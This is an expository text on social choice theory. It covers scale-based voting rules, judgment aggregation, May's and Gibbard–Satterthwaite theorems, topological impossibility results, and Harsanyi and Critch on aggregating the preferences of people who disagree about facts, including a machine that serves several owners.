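B is ahead when all three options are on the menu. If C is removed, the menu rule adjusts each member's scale to the two remaining options. A is then worth 1 to three members and 0 to the other two, so A beats B by three to two. Removing C has reversed the group's ranking of A and B, even though every member ranked C last. With two options and no indifferent members, the menu rule is the same as majority voting.

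The setting rule still counts C when measuring each member's range, so B stays ahead. Now suppose the three members who prefer A come to think C is much less bad, so that B lies halfway between A and C for them. Their value for B falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and B's total falls from 4.7 to 3.5, so A wins with 4. The winner changes even though C isn't available, every member still ranks C last, and no member's ranking has changed.

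Peitler and Schlag defend this sensitivity with Pearce's kindergarten example, in which four children would each get one more toy under *x* and a fifth would die. The menu rule follows the majority and chooses *x*. To apply the setting rule, they add four possible options, and a different one of the other four children dies in each. If one toy then represents a thousandth of each child's range, the four children together lose 0.004 when *y* is chosen instead of *x*, and the fifth gains nearly 1.

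An example from economics shows how much the scale can matter when nobody's life is at stake. A company with no costs sells a product to students and adults. If it is allowed to charge the two groups different prices, students pay 20 dollars and adults pay 35. Otherwise, everyone pays 30. Consumer surplus is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they actually pay. The scaled figures divide each group's surplus by the surplus that group would have if the product were free.

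| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total | Students, scaled | Adults, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Measured in dollars, consumers do better with one price. But with equal numbers of students and adults, the setting rule favours separate prices, because under one price the students lose a larger share of what they could have had than the adults gain. If students made up less than about 29 per cent of the customers, the rule would favour one price.

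These rules compare people by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst options. That works in the kindergarten only because the planner has listed, for each child, an option in which that child dies. If the setting contained just *x* and *y*, the setting rule would also choose *x*. So the answer depends on someone deciding to list four outcomes that nobody has proposed.

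Peitler and Schlag recognise part of this problem. They concede that no single rule suits every situation and warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. They recommend the menu rule for bargaining, because outcomes nobody would agree to should not affect what is fair, and the setting rule for public policy, so that a series of yes-or-no decisions will be consistent. These recommendations narrow the planner's freedom considerably, but a planner who is allowed to define the setting can still influence the result.

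### Voting on the reasons

A group may have to agree on statements instead of ranking options. Suppose the hiring committee will offer A the job only if A is qualified (*p*) and free to start in September (*q*).

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
| Tove | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Condorcet's cycle has the same form, since a majority accepts each of the claims "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", which can't all be true.

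One solution is to vote only on the premises, *p* and *q*, and accept whatever follows from the results. The committee then accepts that A is qualified and free to start, and decides to offer A the job. Before the offer goes out, Sam learns that A lacks a certificate and changes his answer on *p* to no. Now only Ruth accepts *p*, so the committee rejects it and reverses its decision. Yet no member has changed their view of the conclusion, since Ruth still accepts it and Sam and Tove still reject it.

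This reversal is easier to defend than the one under the Borda count. Where someone ranks C is at best statistical evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A, while the truth of "*p* and *q*" depends logically on *p*. When Sam changed his answer, the committee lost its majority for one of the two reasons behind its decision.

Sam and Tove might reply that they opposed the offer all along. If the committee had voted directly on the conclusion, it would have rejected A both times. But the first time, it could not have explained why, because a majority thought A was qualified and a majority thought A was free to start. A body that must give reasons, such as a court, can't easily accept that result.

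Voting on the premises can also override a unanimous view. Suppose the job has three requirements, and each member thinks that A fails a different one. Each requirement gets two votes out of three, so the committee offers A the job although all three members believe that A should not have it. The corresponding condition for rankings is weak Pareto, which the Borda count always satisfies. A defender of voting on premises therefore has to explain why a group may reject its members' unanimous conclusion, as well as why it may reverse its own conclusion. The defender could answer that the members agree on the conclusion for incompatible reasons, each of which a majority rejects.

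Like the Borda count, the procedure gives members a reason to misreport their views. If Sam still believed that A was qualified, he could block the offer by saying that he didn't. The committee could not tell from his answers whether he had really changed his mind.

Changing the voting threshold doesn't remove the underlying conflict. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that when a group judges logically connected statements like these, no procedure can meet four conditions at once. It would have to accept any consistent answers from the members, always produce a complete and consistent result, treat the members equally, and decide every statement in the same way from the members' answers to that statement alone. As with Arrow's theorem, a group can avoid this conflict by letting its view of one question depend on what its members think about others.

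### What a group's judgments depend on

List and Pettit's *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) uses results of this kind to explain how a group can be a rational agent distinct from its members without being anything mysterious. It describes the relation between the group and its members as supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supervenience and Determination*). Profile dependence therefore requires the group's ranking to supervene on its members' rankings, and pairwise independence requires the group's ranking of each pair of options to supervene on the members' rankings of that pair.

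List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgment on a statement can't generally be a function of the members' judgments on that statement alone. It depends on the members' whole sets of judgments, a relation List and Pettit call "setwise" as opposed to "proposition-wise". We can't work out the committee's judgment just from knowing that Ruth accepts the conclusion and that Sam and Tove reject it, because the committee accepted the conclusion before Sam changed his answer on *p* and rejected it afterwards. On this account, the group can change its judgment on a question when no member changes theirs on it, but only if some member changes a judgment on another question.

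The committee's judgment depends on its procedure as well as its members' nine answers. Given the answers in the table, the committee accepts the conclusion if it votes on the premises and rejects it if it votes directly on the conclusion. A group can therefore change its judgment by changing its procedure, even if all its members' judgments stay the same, just as the hiring committee could by abandoning the Borda count.

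*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), a direct reply, argues that a rational group does not need even setwise supervenience. ("Doxastic" means about belief.) It accepts the close formal analogy between the proposition-wise version and Arrow's framework, and uses that analogy to explain why List and Pettit found no impossibility theorem for the setwise version. But it argues on empirical grounds that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some members' behavioural dispositions is probably enough to remove the mystery about group agents.

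A committee that keeps minutes could work this way. Suppose last year's minutes record that A is qualified. The members keep this decision in force by following the minutes when they draw up shortlists and answer enquiries. Another committee whose members have the same opinions of A might have recorded the opposite and follow that just as consistently. Both committees depend on their members' cooperation, but the members' opinions of A do not determine either committee's view. Similarly, Ruth and Sam's weekly meeting could stay on Monday or on Friday with the same two rankings.

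List and Pettit could answer that the members of the two committees have different whole sets of judgments, because they believe different things about what the minutes contain. That would preserve setwise supervenience, but only by counting the members' beliefs about the group itself among their judgments. We would then learn less from it about how a group's view of A depends on its members' views of A.

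*Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* questions whether a group's beliefs should be a function of its members' beliefs. It argues that a group's beliefs should instead follow the group's own reasons, which for factual questions means its evidence. On this view, the impossibility theorems don't limit what a group should believe, because they concern ways of combining members' attitudes. The group should change its beliefs when its evidence changes, whether or not any member's beliefs have changed.

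It can be hard to say what a group's evidence is. Suppose all three members of a committee think A is qualified. Ruth knows that the job requires a driving licence, and Sam knows that A doesn't have one, but they have never discussed it. If the committee's evidence includes everything its members know, it ought to reject A, although no member yet has a reason to vote that way. If its evidence includes only what members have reported at a meeting, it should continue to accept A until Ruth and Sam share what they know there, and by then they will have changed their minds too.

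## The direction and size of the group's response

When members change their preferences, we expect the group's preferences to change in the same direction, and perhaps not by too much. Pairwise independence requires neither. For example, a committee that always reverses Ruth's ranking satisfies this condition, even though it changes its ranking in the opposite direction whenever she changes hers.

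### Majority rule between two options

With only two options, a condition on direction nearly determines the rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that gives exactly one result (*x*, *y* or a tie) for every profile and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. These three conditions are also among Maskin's conditions for the Borda count. With two options, neutrality requires the result to reverse if every member reverses their vote. Positive responsiveness requires *x* to win if *x* was winning or tied and a member shifts towards it.

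A member can shift towards *x* by moving from preferring *y* to being indifferent, or from being indifferent to preferring *x*. If the group was tied between *x* and *y*, positive association allows it to remain tied after such a shift, but positive responsiveness requires even one member's shift to break the tie in favour of *x*.

The proof begins with anonymity, which implies that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the numbers are equal and *x* wins. If everyone reverses their vote, *y* must win by neutrality. But the numbers are the same as before, so *x* must also win, which is a contradiction. Equal votes therefore produce a tie. Now suppose *x* leads by one vote. If one of its supporters became indifferent, the votes would be equal and the result would be a tie. When she returns to *x*, positive responsiveness makes *x* the winner. Repeating this step shows that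 *x* wins with any larger lead. By neutrality, *y* wins whenever it has more votes.

*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen 2009), a set of slides on May's article, illustrates what each condition excludes. Counting one member's vote twice violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for *x* but not for *y* violates neutrality, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group may have good reason to favour one side, as a jury does when it presumes innocence. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees violates positive responsiveness.

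Weakening the last condition allows rules other than majority rule. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, considers rules that are anonymous and neutral and never penalise an option for gaining support. If no member is indifferent, these are the rules that set a quota of more than half the votes and declare a tie when neither option reaches it. With nine members there are six such rules, one for each quota from five to nine and one that always declares a tie. Under a quota of seven, the result is a tie whether *x* has five votes or six. None of the six rules responds in the wrong direction, but only majority rule responds to every vote that could break a tie.

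May suggested that his result also covered larger sets of options, because a group could build its choices from its preferences between two options at a time. Arrow objected that this works only if those preferences are transitive. He added that with more than two options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including the Borda count and choosing the option with the most first-place rankings.

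### When more support makes an option lose

Some widely used rules respond in the wrong direction once there are three options. Suppose 17 voters use instant-runoff voting.

| | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Six voters | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Five voters | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| Four voters | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Two voters | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| First places | A 6, B 6, C 5 | A 8, C 5, B 4 |
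| Eliminated | C | B |
| Final count | A 11, B 6 | C 9, A 8 |

Between the votes, two voters raise A from second place to first, and nobody else changes anything. As a result, A loses to C, which those two voters like least.

A's extra first places came at B's expense, so B was eliminated before C and A faced a stronger opponent in the final. Every candidate would have lost a head-to-head vote against one of the others, since nine of the 17 voters preferred C to A throughout, 12 preferred B to C, and 11 preferred A to B. A defender of the rule could point to the majority for C over A and say that A was lucky to win the first time, but that doesn't explain why A should lose after gaining support.

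### Winners that lose only after falling

Maskin monotonicity, named after Eric Maskin, is a stronger condition on choice rules. It allows the winner to change only if some member who preferred it to another option no longer does. So if *x* wins at one profile, it must also win at any second profile where each member still prefers *x* to every option they ranked below it at the first profile. Here and in the next two theorems, members' rankings contain no ties.

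Under ordinary monotonicity, a winning option still wins if members raise it and keep the other options in the same order. Under Maskin monotonicity, it also still wins if members reorder the other options, as long as none moves from below it to above it in any member's ranking. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) makes a similar division, deriving Maskin monotonicity from ordinary monotonicity and a second condition it calls swap invariance.

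The Borda count satisfies the ordinary condition but not Maskin's. In the earlier example with five members, B wins once two of them rank the options B, C, A. If those two move A back above C, A wins, although B is still first in their rankings and hasn't fallen in anyone else's. Maskin monotonicity allows the hiring committee's reversal because B fell below D in Ruth's ranking, so in that respect it is more permissive than pairwise independence.

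Choosing by first places fails as well. Grossi gives a version of a vote in the Roman senate, where Pliny called for this method.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 102 senators | A, B, C |
| 101 senators | B, A, C |
| 100 senators | C, B, A |

A has the most first places. But if the last group moves B above C, as C's supporters in the senate in fact did, B gets 201 first places. These senators ranked A last before and after, so Maskin monotonicity would require A to remain the winner. It is not obvious that A should, since 201 of the 303 senators preferred B to A all along.

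Maskin monotonicity is far more demanding than it looks. In 1977 Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite studied choice rules that cover every profile when there are at least three options. They proved that if such a rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity and always chooses an option that everyone ranks first, then some member is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

The proof constructs a group ranking from the winners. We move two options, *x* and *y*, into the top two places of every member's ranking, without changing anyone's order of the two. *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Baryshnikov and Root, 2023) shows that the winner must then be *x* or *y*. If some other option *z* won, every member could put *x* first without lowering *z* relative to any other option. So *z* would still have to win, even though everyone now ranked *x* first.

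Suppose *x* wins. Then *y* can't win at any profile where the members divide over *x* and *y* in the same way. If *y* did win at such a profile, we could again move the two options to the top. *y* would not have fallen against any option, so it would still win, but we already know that *x* wins at the resulting profile. How the members divide over a pair therefore determines which of the two is ahead, whatever they think of the other options.

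The resulting comparisons satisfy pairwise independence. They also satisfy weak Pareto, because if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is everyone's first choice once the two are moved to the top. They can't form a cycle, because if we move three options to the top of every ranking, one of them must win, by the same reasoning as before, and the winner must be ahead of the other two. So the comparisons form a ranking at every profile. By Arrow's theorem there is a dictator, and the dictator's favourite always wins.

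### Strategic voting

In the example with 17 voters, if A is now really the first choice of the two who changed their ballots, they would have done better to keep ranking B first, because A would then have won. A single voter may be able to do this alone. Suppose only one of the two has moved A to first place, and the rule eliminates C when B and C tie for last. A still wins. If the second voter honestly moves A to first place too, C wins, so that voter has a reason to lie.

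A choice rule is strategy-proof if no member can get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. For rules that cover every profile, strategy-proofness is equivalent to Maskin monotonicity, which restricts when a group's choice may change.

To see why strategy-proofness implies the other condition, suppose A wins, but B wins after Sam changes his ranking without lowering A against any other option. If Sam originally preferred B to A, he could have got B by reporting his new ranking earlier. If he preferred A to B, he still does, and he can get A back by reporting his old ranking. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof. When several members change their rankings, we can apply the argument to one member at a time.

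In the other direction, suppose Sam prefers B to A and can make B win instead of A by lying. Now consider the profile in which he ranks B first and A second. Compared with his true ranking, A has not fallen against anything, because he already preferred B to A. Compared with his false ranking, B has not fallen either, because it is now first. Maskin monotonicity would therefore require both A and B to win.

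The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975, now follows. It states that if there are three or more options and each can win at some profile, every strategy-proof choice rule has a dictator. If *x* wins at some profile, then by Maskin monotonicity it still wins when every member moves it to the top of their ranking, and it also wins at every other profile where everyone ranks it first. The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem then applies.

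The result gives groups some reason to want Maskin monotonicity even if they see nothing wrong with the changes it forbids. The French Academy of Sciences tried the Borda count and, according to Grossi, gave it up because members could manipulate it. Borda answered that his scheme was "intended for only honest men."

A group can also avoid the theorem by narrowing what the rule has to cover. Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof, and so is choosing the middle favourite when preferences are single-peaked. In the earlier salary example, the committee chose 50,000 pounds, which was Sam's favourite. Tove, who wanted 60,000, couldn't have raised the salary by exaggerating, because Sam's favourite would still have been in the middle. Claiming to want 40,000 would only have lowered it.

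More generally, *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) considers rules that choose the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote, whenever there is one. These rules satisfy Maskin monotonicity if we consider only profiles that have a Condorcet winner, because a winner that has not fallen in anyone's ranking keeps all its majorities. They can violate it when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tove have Condorcet's rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and the committee settles the cycle by choosing A. If Sam moves C above B, C beats both other options and must win, although A was last in Sam's ranking and still is.

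Another approach is to let the rule return several winners. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) replaces Maskin monotonicity with a condition under which the set of winners must stay the same when members lower options outside it. Several attractive rules satisfy this condition, including one that excludes an option only when every member prefers the same other option to it. The condition also ensures a form of strategy-proofness suited to sets. But a group that needs one winner still has to choose from the set. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the complete procedure is then open to manipulation unless it has a dictator, restricts which options can win or uses chance.

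### Preferences on a circle

All these conditions concern the direction of the group's response. A condition on its size would require that a small change in the members' preferences produce only a small change in the group's. In 1980 Graciela Chichilnisky proved that for some kinds of preference no fair rule can guarantee this.

Suppose Ruth and Sam are advising a town on its parks and libraries. Each wants a change in some direction, such as more parks and fewer libraries, or more of both. We can draw these directions as arrows on a map, with more parks to the east and more libraries to the north, and record each person's preference as a point on a circle. *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) notes that Chichilnisky used this example with linear preferences, meaning that a person always trades one good against the other at the same rate.

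The group also needs a direction. An obvious rule is to go halfway between the two members' directions along the shorter arc, but then a small change in one member's direction can nearly reverse the group's. If Ruth's direction is 0 degrees and Sam's is 179, the group's is 89.5. If Sam moves to 181 degrees, the shorter arc runs round the other side of the circle, and the group's direction becomes 270.5.

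Chichilnisky's theorem shows that we can't repair this by choosing a cleverer rule. No rule on the circle meets all three of these conditions:

- Continuity: the group's direction never jumps when the members' directions change gradually.
- Anonymity: exchanging the members' directions makes no difference.
- Unanimity: if the members have the same direction, it is also the group's.

For two members, the proof works by counting turns. Suppose Ruth's direction stays fixed while Sam's turns once anticlockwise around the circle. By continuity, the group's direction moves without jumping, and it ends where it began, so it makes a whole number of turns, *d*. This number may be zero, and it is negative if the group's direction turns clockwise. It is the same whatever Ruth's direction is, because changing her direction gradually could change *d* only gradually, and a whole number can change only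 by jumping. By anonymity, the group's direction also makes *d* turns if Sam's stays fixed and Ruth's turns once anticlockwise.

If Ruth turns once and then Sam does, the group therefore makes 2*d* turns. The total is the same if they turn at the same time, since we can shift gradually from one way of turning to the other, and the total again can't change gradually. But if they start from the same direction and turn together, they agree throughout, so by unanimity the group makes exactly one turn. Hence

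2*d* = 1,

which no whole number satisfies. With *k* members the equation is *kd* = 1, so the result holds for any group of two or more. Chèze (2016), in *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox*, states it for spheres as well as circles.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Going halfway along the shorter arc fails only continuity, if we add a rule for exact opposites. Adding the two angles fails only unanimity, because two members at 90 degrees would put the group at 180. Copying Ruth fails only anonymity, as does doubling Ruth's angle and subtracting Sam's. This last rule has no dictator, but if Sam alone turns, the group turns in the opposite direction.

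### Rankings of three options

Rankings of a few applicants don't vary gradually, but they have a similar shape. Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, arranges the rankings of three options in a circle. The six rankings without ties come in this order:

ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC, and back to ABC.

The six rankings of three options without ties can be arranged in a circle so that neighbours differ by one swap. Between each pair of neighbours is the ranking in which the two swapped options tie. The circle therefore contains twelve of the thirteen possible rankings, all except the three-way tie. The three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, ABC, CAB and BCA, are evenly spaced around the circle, so none of them is between the other two.

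Fang replaces continuity with a condition suited to this arrangement. If members turn some of their strict preferences into ties, the group may do the same, but it must not gain a new strict preference or reverse an old one. On these twelve rankings, no anonymous and unanimous rule satisfies the condition.

The thirteenth ranking, in which all three options tie, belongs in the centre of the circle and fills it in. The group can then adopt the most detailed ranking that can be reached from every member's ranking by merging neighbouring places into ties. If Ruth ranks the options A, B, C and Sam ranks them B, A, C, the group ties A with B and puts C last. This rule is anonymous and unanimous and satisfies Fang's condition. However, if Ruth's ranking is A, B, C and Sam's is C, A, B, the group must tie all three options even though both members prefer A to B, so the rule violates weak Pareto.

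The town could avoid the problem in the same way by allowing people to have no preferred direction, or only a weak one. The possible preferences would then fill a disc, and the group could take the average of its members' positions. If Ruth and Sam wanted opposite changes equally strongly, the average would be the centre, and the group would have no preference.

A disc is contractible, meaning that we can shrink it to a point within itself without tearing it, but a circle is not. Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1983 that contractibility essentially determines whether a fair continuous rule exists. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, strengthened the result by showing that, for a broad class of connected spaces, contractibility is necessary even if the rule has to work for only one fixed number of members. The space of single-peaked preferences is contractible.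 If B is the middle option, the possible rankings without ties are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, which form an arc of neighbouring rankings on Fang's circle. Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones, which makes majority voting consistent, therefore also removes this obstacle to a fair continuous rule.

### Measuring change by distance

Nicholas Baigent obtained a related impossibility in 1987 without using continuity. He assumed a measure of distance between rankings, and took the distance between two profiles to be the sum of the distances between each member's two rankings. His condition, proximity preservation, compares two possible changes from the same starting profile. If the members' rankings move less in total under the first change than under the second, the group's ranking must not move further under the first. Baigent proved that no anonymous and unanimous rule preserves proximity.

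Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, give a one-paragraph proof of a stronger result, and an example shows its main idea. Suppose Ruth and Sam both rank three applicants A, B, C, and Tove ranks them C, B, A. If Sam and Tove exchanged rankings, two members' rankings would change, but by anonymity the group's ranking would stay the same. Now suppose instead that only Tove changes her ranking, to match Sam's. This is a smaller change than the exchange, so it can't change the group's ranking either. Everyone now ranks the applicants A, B, C, so the group does too, and it must have ranked them that way before Tove's change.

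But Sam could have adopted Tove's ranking instead, and then Ruth could have done the same. Each of these moves is also smaller than an exchange, so the group's ranking must stay the same. This time everyone ends with C, B, A, so the group would need two different rankings at the original profile.

Eckert and Lane show that the conflict arises even without unanimity. A member can get from any ranking to any other by first adopting a colleague's ranking, and none of these steps can change the group's result. An anonymous rule that preserves proximity must therefore give the same result at every profile.

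Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, finds and repairs an apparent gap in Baigent's proof for groups with an odd number of members, but argues that the condition is too strong. It limits the effect of small changes, as Baigent intended, but it also prevents a large change from having less effect than a small one. Members' changes can cancel out, as they do when Sam and Tove exchange rankings, and there is then no reason to require the group's ranking to change. Even a rule that copies Ruth's ranking violates the condition in a group of three. If Sam and Tove both reverse their rankings, the group's ranking stays the same, but if Ruth alone reverses hers, it changes.

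Huang proposes a weaker version that compares two changes only if every member moves less under one than under the other. He regards this as closer to a Pareto condition than to continuity. It avoids the objection about copying Ruth, but it still conflicts with anonymity and unanimity in a group of two. Suppose Ruth ranks the options A, B, C and Sam ranks them C, B, A, and we measure distance by counting swaps of neighbouring options. If they exchange rankings, each moves by three swaps, and anonymity requires the group's ranking to stay the same. It must therefore also stay the same whenever each of them moves by fewer than three swaps. But both could move to B, A, C within that limit, or both to B, C, A, and unanimity requires a different group ranking in each case.

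Another remedy is to ignore who holds which ranking when measuring the distance between profiles, so that an exchange of rankings between members counts as no change. *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework* takes this approach but still finds a conflict with a very weak condition on how one change may compensate for another. Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *The proximity condition*, combine distance with direction. They require that when a profile moves closer to one person's view, the group does not move further from it. They prove that only dictatorships satisfy this requirement within one class of rules, which merge numbers measured on scales with an arbitrary zero and unit.

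### What counts as a small change?

People usually want continuity because it keeps small errors in recording preferences from doing much harm. This is a reason to avoid frequent jumps, but it doesn't obviously require a group to avoid all of them. The rule that goes halfway along the shorter arc jumps only when Ruth and Sam want opposite things, so a small error can have a large effect only when they are almost exactly opposed.

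A more basic objection is that continuity depends on which preferences we regard as close, and the preferences alone don't settle this. Baigent (2010), in *Topological theories of social choice*, treats whether continuity is justified as an open question for the whole topological approach, since the approach's main results depend on continuity. Schenone (2025), in *Final Topology for Preference Spaces*, points out that, depending on how we define closeness between preferences, a model may respond smoothly to small changes in people's utilities but not to small changes in their preferences, or the reverse.

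With infinitely many members, whether a suitable rule exists can depend on how we define closeness between profiles. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* (1994) reports that no continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists for a countably infinite group if we call two profiles close when the preferences of some finite list of members are close, however much the others differ. Suitable rules do exist if we call profiles close only when all members' preferences are uniformly close.

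The same difficulty arises for the hiring committee. Swapping two neighbouring applicants is the smallest change Ruth can make to a ranking without ties. If she swaps them because she has learned that one of them falsified a reference, she may not consider the change small, and the committee may have good reason to make a large change in response.

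## Members who disagree about the facts

Members often rank options by their expected consequences, and they may disagree about what those will be. Ann and Bob share a car, and on Thursday they have to settle who will have it on Saturday. In outcome *x* Ann gets the car, and in outcome *y* Bob does. Ann prefers *x* and Bob prefers *y*, whatever the weather. Ann thinks the probability of rain on Friday is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.1. They agree that Ann will have the car if it rains on Friday and Bob will have it if it doesn't, since each thinks they will probably get it. It rains, so Ann gets the car. Whether the group favours *x* or *y* depended on the weather, even though neither Ann nor Bob changed their preference between the two.

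### When everyone shares the same beliefs

This could not happen if Ann and Bob agreed about the weather. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society whose members all rank gambles by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. The group also ranks gambles by expected utility, using a utility function of its own. Harsanyi proved that if the group also satisfies Pareto indifference, its utility for any outcome *o* is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

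U(*o*) = *w*₁U₁(*o*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*o*) + *b*.

The weighted sum follows from how gambles combine. Pareto indifference means that the group's value for a gamble depends only on the members' expected utilities. If we toss a coin between two gambles, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the group's. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportion, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. Dietrich (2021) explains in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that the weights are all positive if the group also satisfies strong Pareto.

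No probability appears in the formula, so news about the weather can't change how such a group ranks *x* and *y*.

### How a bet shifts the weights

Let each person's utility be 1 for having the car and 0 for not having it. Each judges a plan by their own beliefs.

| Plan | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always *x* | 1 | 0 |
| Always *y* | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
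| *x* if rain, *y* if not | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *y* if rain, *x* if not | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both members prefer the bet on the weather to the coin toss. Their expected utilities from the bet add up to 1.8, although only one of them can have the car.

To see what this does to Harsanyi's weights, let *w*ᴀ and *w*ʙ be the starting weights, and *p*ᴀ and *p*ʙ the probabilities that Ann and Bob give to rain. A plan specifies an action *r* for rain and an action *d* for dry weather. Its weighted total is

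*w*ᴀ[*p*ᴀUᴀ(*r*) + (1 − *p*ᴀ)Uᴀ(*d*)] + *w*ʙ[*p*ʙUʙ(*r*) + (1 − *p*ʙ)Uʙ(*d*)].

The terms that involve *r* are

*w*ᴀ*p*ᴀUᴀ(*r*) + *w*ʙ*p*ʙUʙ(*r*).

The other terms depend only on *d*, so the best plan uses the *r* that makes this expression largest. The expression is again a weighted sum of utilities, but each person's weight is now multiplied by the probability they gave to rain. With equal starting weights, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's after rain is 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1, and after a dry Friday it is 1 to 9.

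With equal starting weights, the group goes from a tie between *x* and *y* to preferring one of them. Unequal weights can reverse the group's preference. If Ann starts with 0.4 and Bob with 0.6, the group prefers *y* on Thursday. Rain changes the weights to 0.36 and 0.06, and the group then prefers *x*.

Constancy over time therefore fails, and so does profile dependence. If Ann had expected dry weather and Bob had expected rain, they would have the same preferences on Saturday as they actually do, because both would know that it had rained. Yet the group would favour Bob. Its ranking depends on old forecasts that no longer affect what either person wants.

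### A machine with several owners

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves a general version of this result for a machine that acts on behalf of two or more people. His motivation is that two countries might build a powerful AI system together, instead of racing to build rival ones, if they could agree on whom it should serve. A couple buying a household robot face a smaller version of the same problem.

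At each step, the machine receives an observation and chooses an action. Its policy specifies what to do after every possible history of observations and actions. The owners may disagree about how the world works, and each uses their own beliefs to judge a policy. A policy is Pareto optimal in Critch's sense if no other policy gives both owners a higher expected utility. Critch proves that a policy has this property exactly when there are starting weights, neither of them negative, for which the machine always chooses the action that maximises

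*w*₁P₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂P₂E₂[U₂].

Here P₁ is the probability the first owner originally assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, allowing for the effects of the machine's own actions. E₁[U₁] is the first owner's expected utility under that owner's updated beliefs, and P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the corresponding quantities for the second owner. If the owners share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's, with fixed weights.

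The proof replaces the two owners with one imaginary decision-maker. A hidden coin, biased according to the starting weights, picks one of the owners. The world works as that owner believes, and that owner's wishes are the right ones to satisfy. With each observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin picked the owner whose beliefs predicted it better. Because the coin determines both the facts and the goals, evidence about the facts also changes how much weight each owner's goals get.

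In the car example, a machine with fixed, equal weights could still carry out the bet, because *x* and *y* tie and it could use the weather to break the tie. Critch rules this out with an example in which a robot divides a cake between its two owners. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and the other is 90 per cent sure that they will show it as green. If the whole cake goes to whoever is right, each owner expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing it. No fixed weights achieve this. The robot shares the cake if the larger weight is less than twice the smaller, and gives it all to the owner with the larger weight if that weight is more than twice the smaller. At exactly two to one, it could use the colour to choose between these two options, but the owner with the smaller weight would still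 expect no more than 20.

A milder disagreement would shift the weights without changing how the robot divides the cake. If each owner were only 60 per cent sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and a robot with equal starting weights would share the cake whatever colour it was.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, restate the theorem and build a simple agent that settles bets this way. Neither paper specifies which starting weights the owners should choose, and a machine that serves only one of them is also Pareto optimal. The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ann has seen a weather forecast and Bob hasn't, Bob would do better to ask her about it than to bet against her.

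Critch also leaves open how to get owners to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose Bob thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, Ann thinks it is 0.9, and they have equal starting weights. If Bob reports 0.8, Ann gets the car when it rains, so by his own estimate he has only a 0.2 chance of getting it. If he reports 0.95 instead, the machine gives him the car when it rains, and he puts his chance at 0.8.

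### Why the group can't have beliefs of its own

On Thursday, Ann and Bob both preferred the bet to a coin toss. Ex ante Pareto requires the group to follow shared preferences like this one, which members form from their own beliefs before the uncertainty is resolved. Critch's machine can do this because it uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an option serves that person's wishes.

We might prefer a group with one probability for rain and one utility function, like an ordinary rational person. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result about such groups in 1979, and the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995. The car example shows where the difficulty lies. Let *q* be the group's probability for rain. Both people prefer "*x* if rain, *y* if not" to "*y* if rain, *x* if not", so by ex ante Pareto

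*q*U(*x*) + (1 − *q*)U(*y*) > *q*U(*y*) + (1 − *q*)U(*x*),

which simplifies to

(2*q* − 1)(U(*x*) − U(*y*)) > 0.

The group must either expect rain and prefer *x*, like Ann, or expect dry weather and prefer *y*, like Bob. It can't remain neutral or combine Ann's forecast with Bob's wishes.

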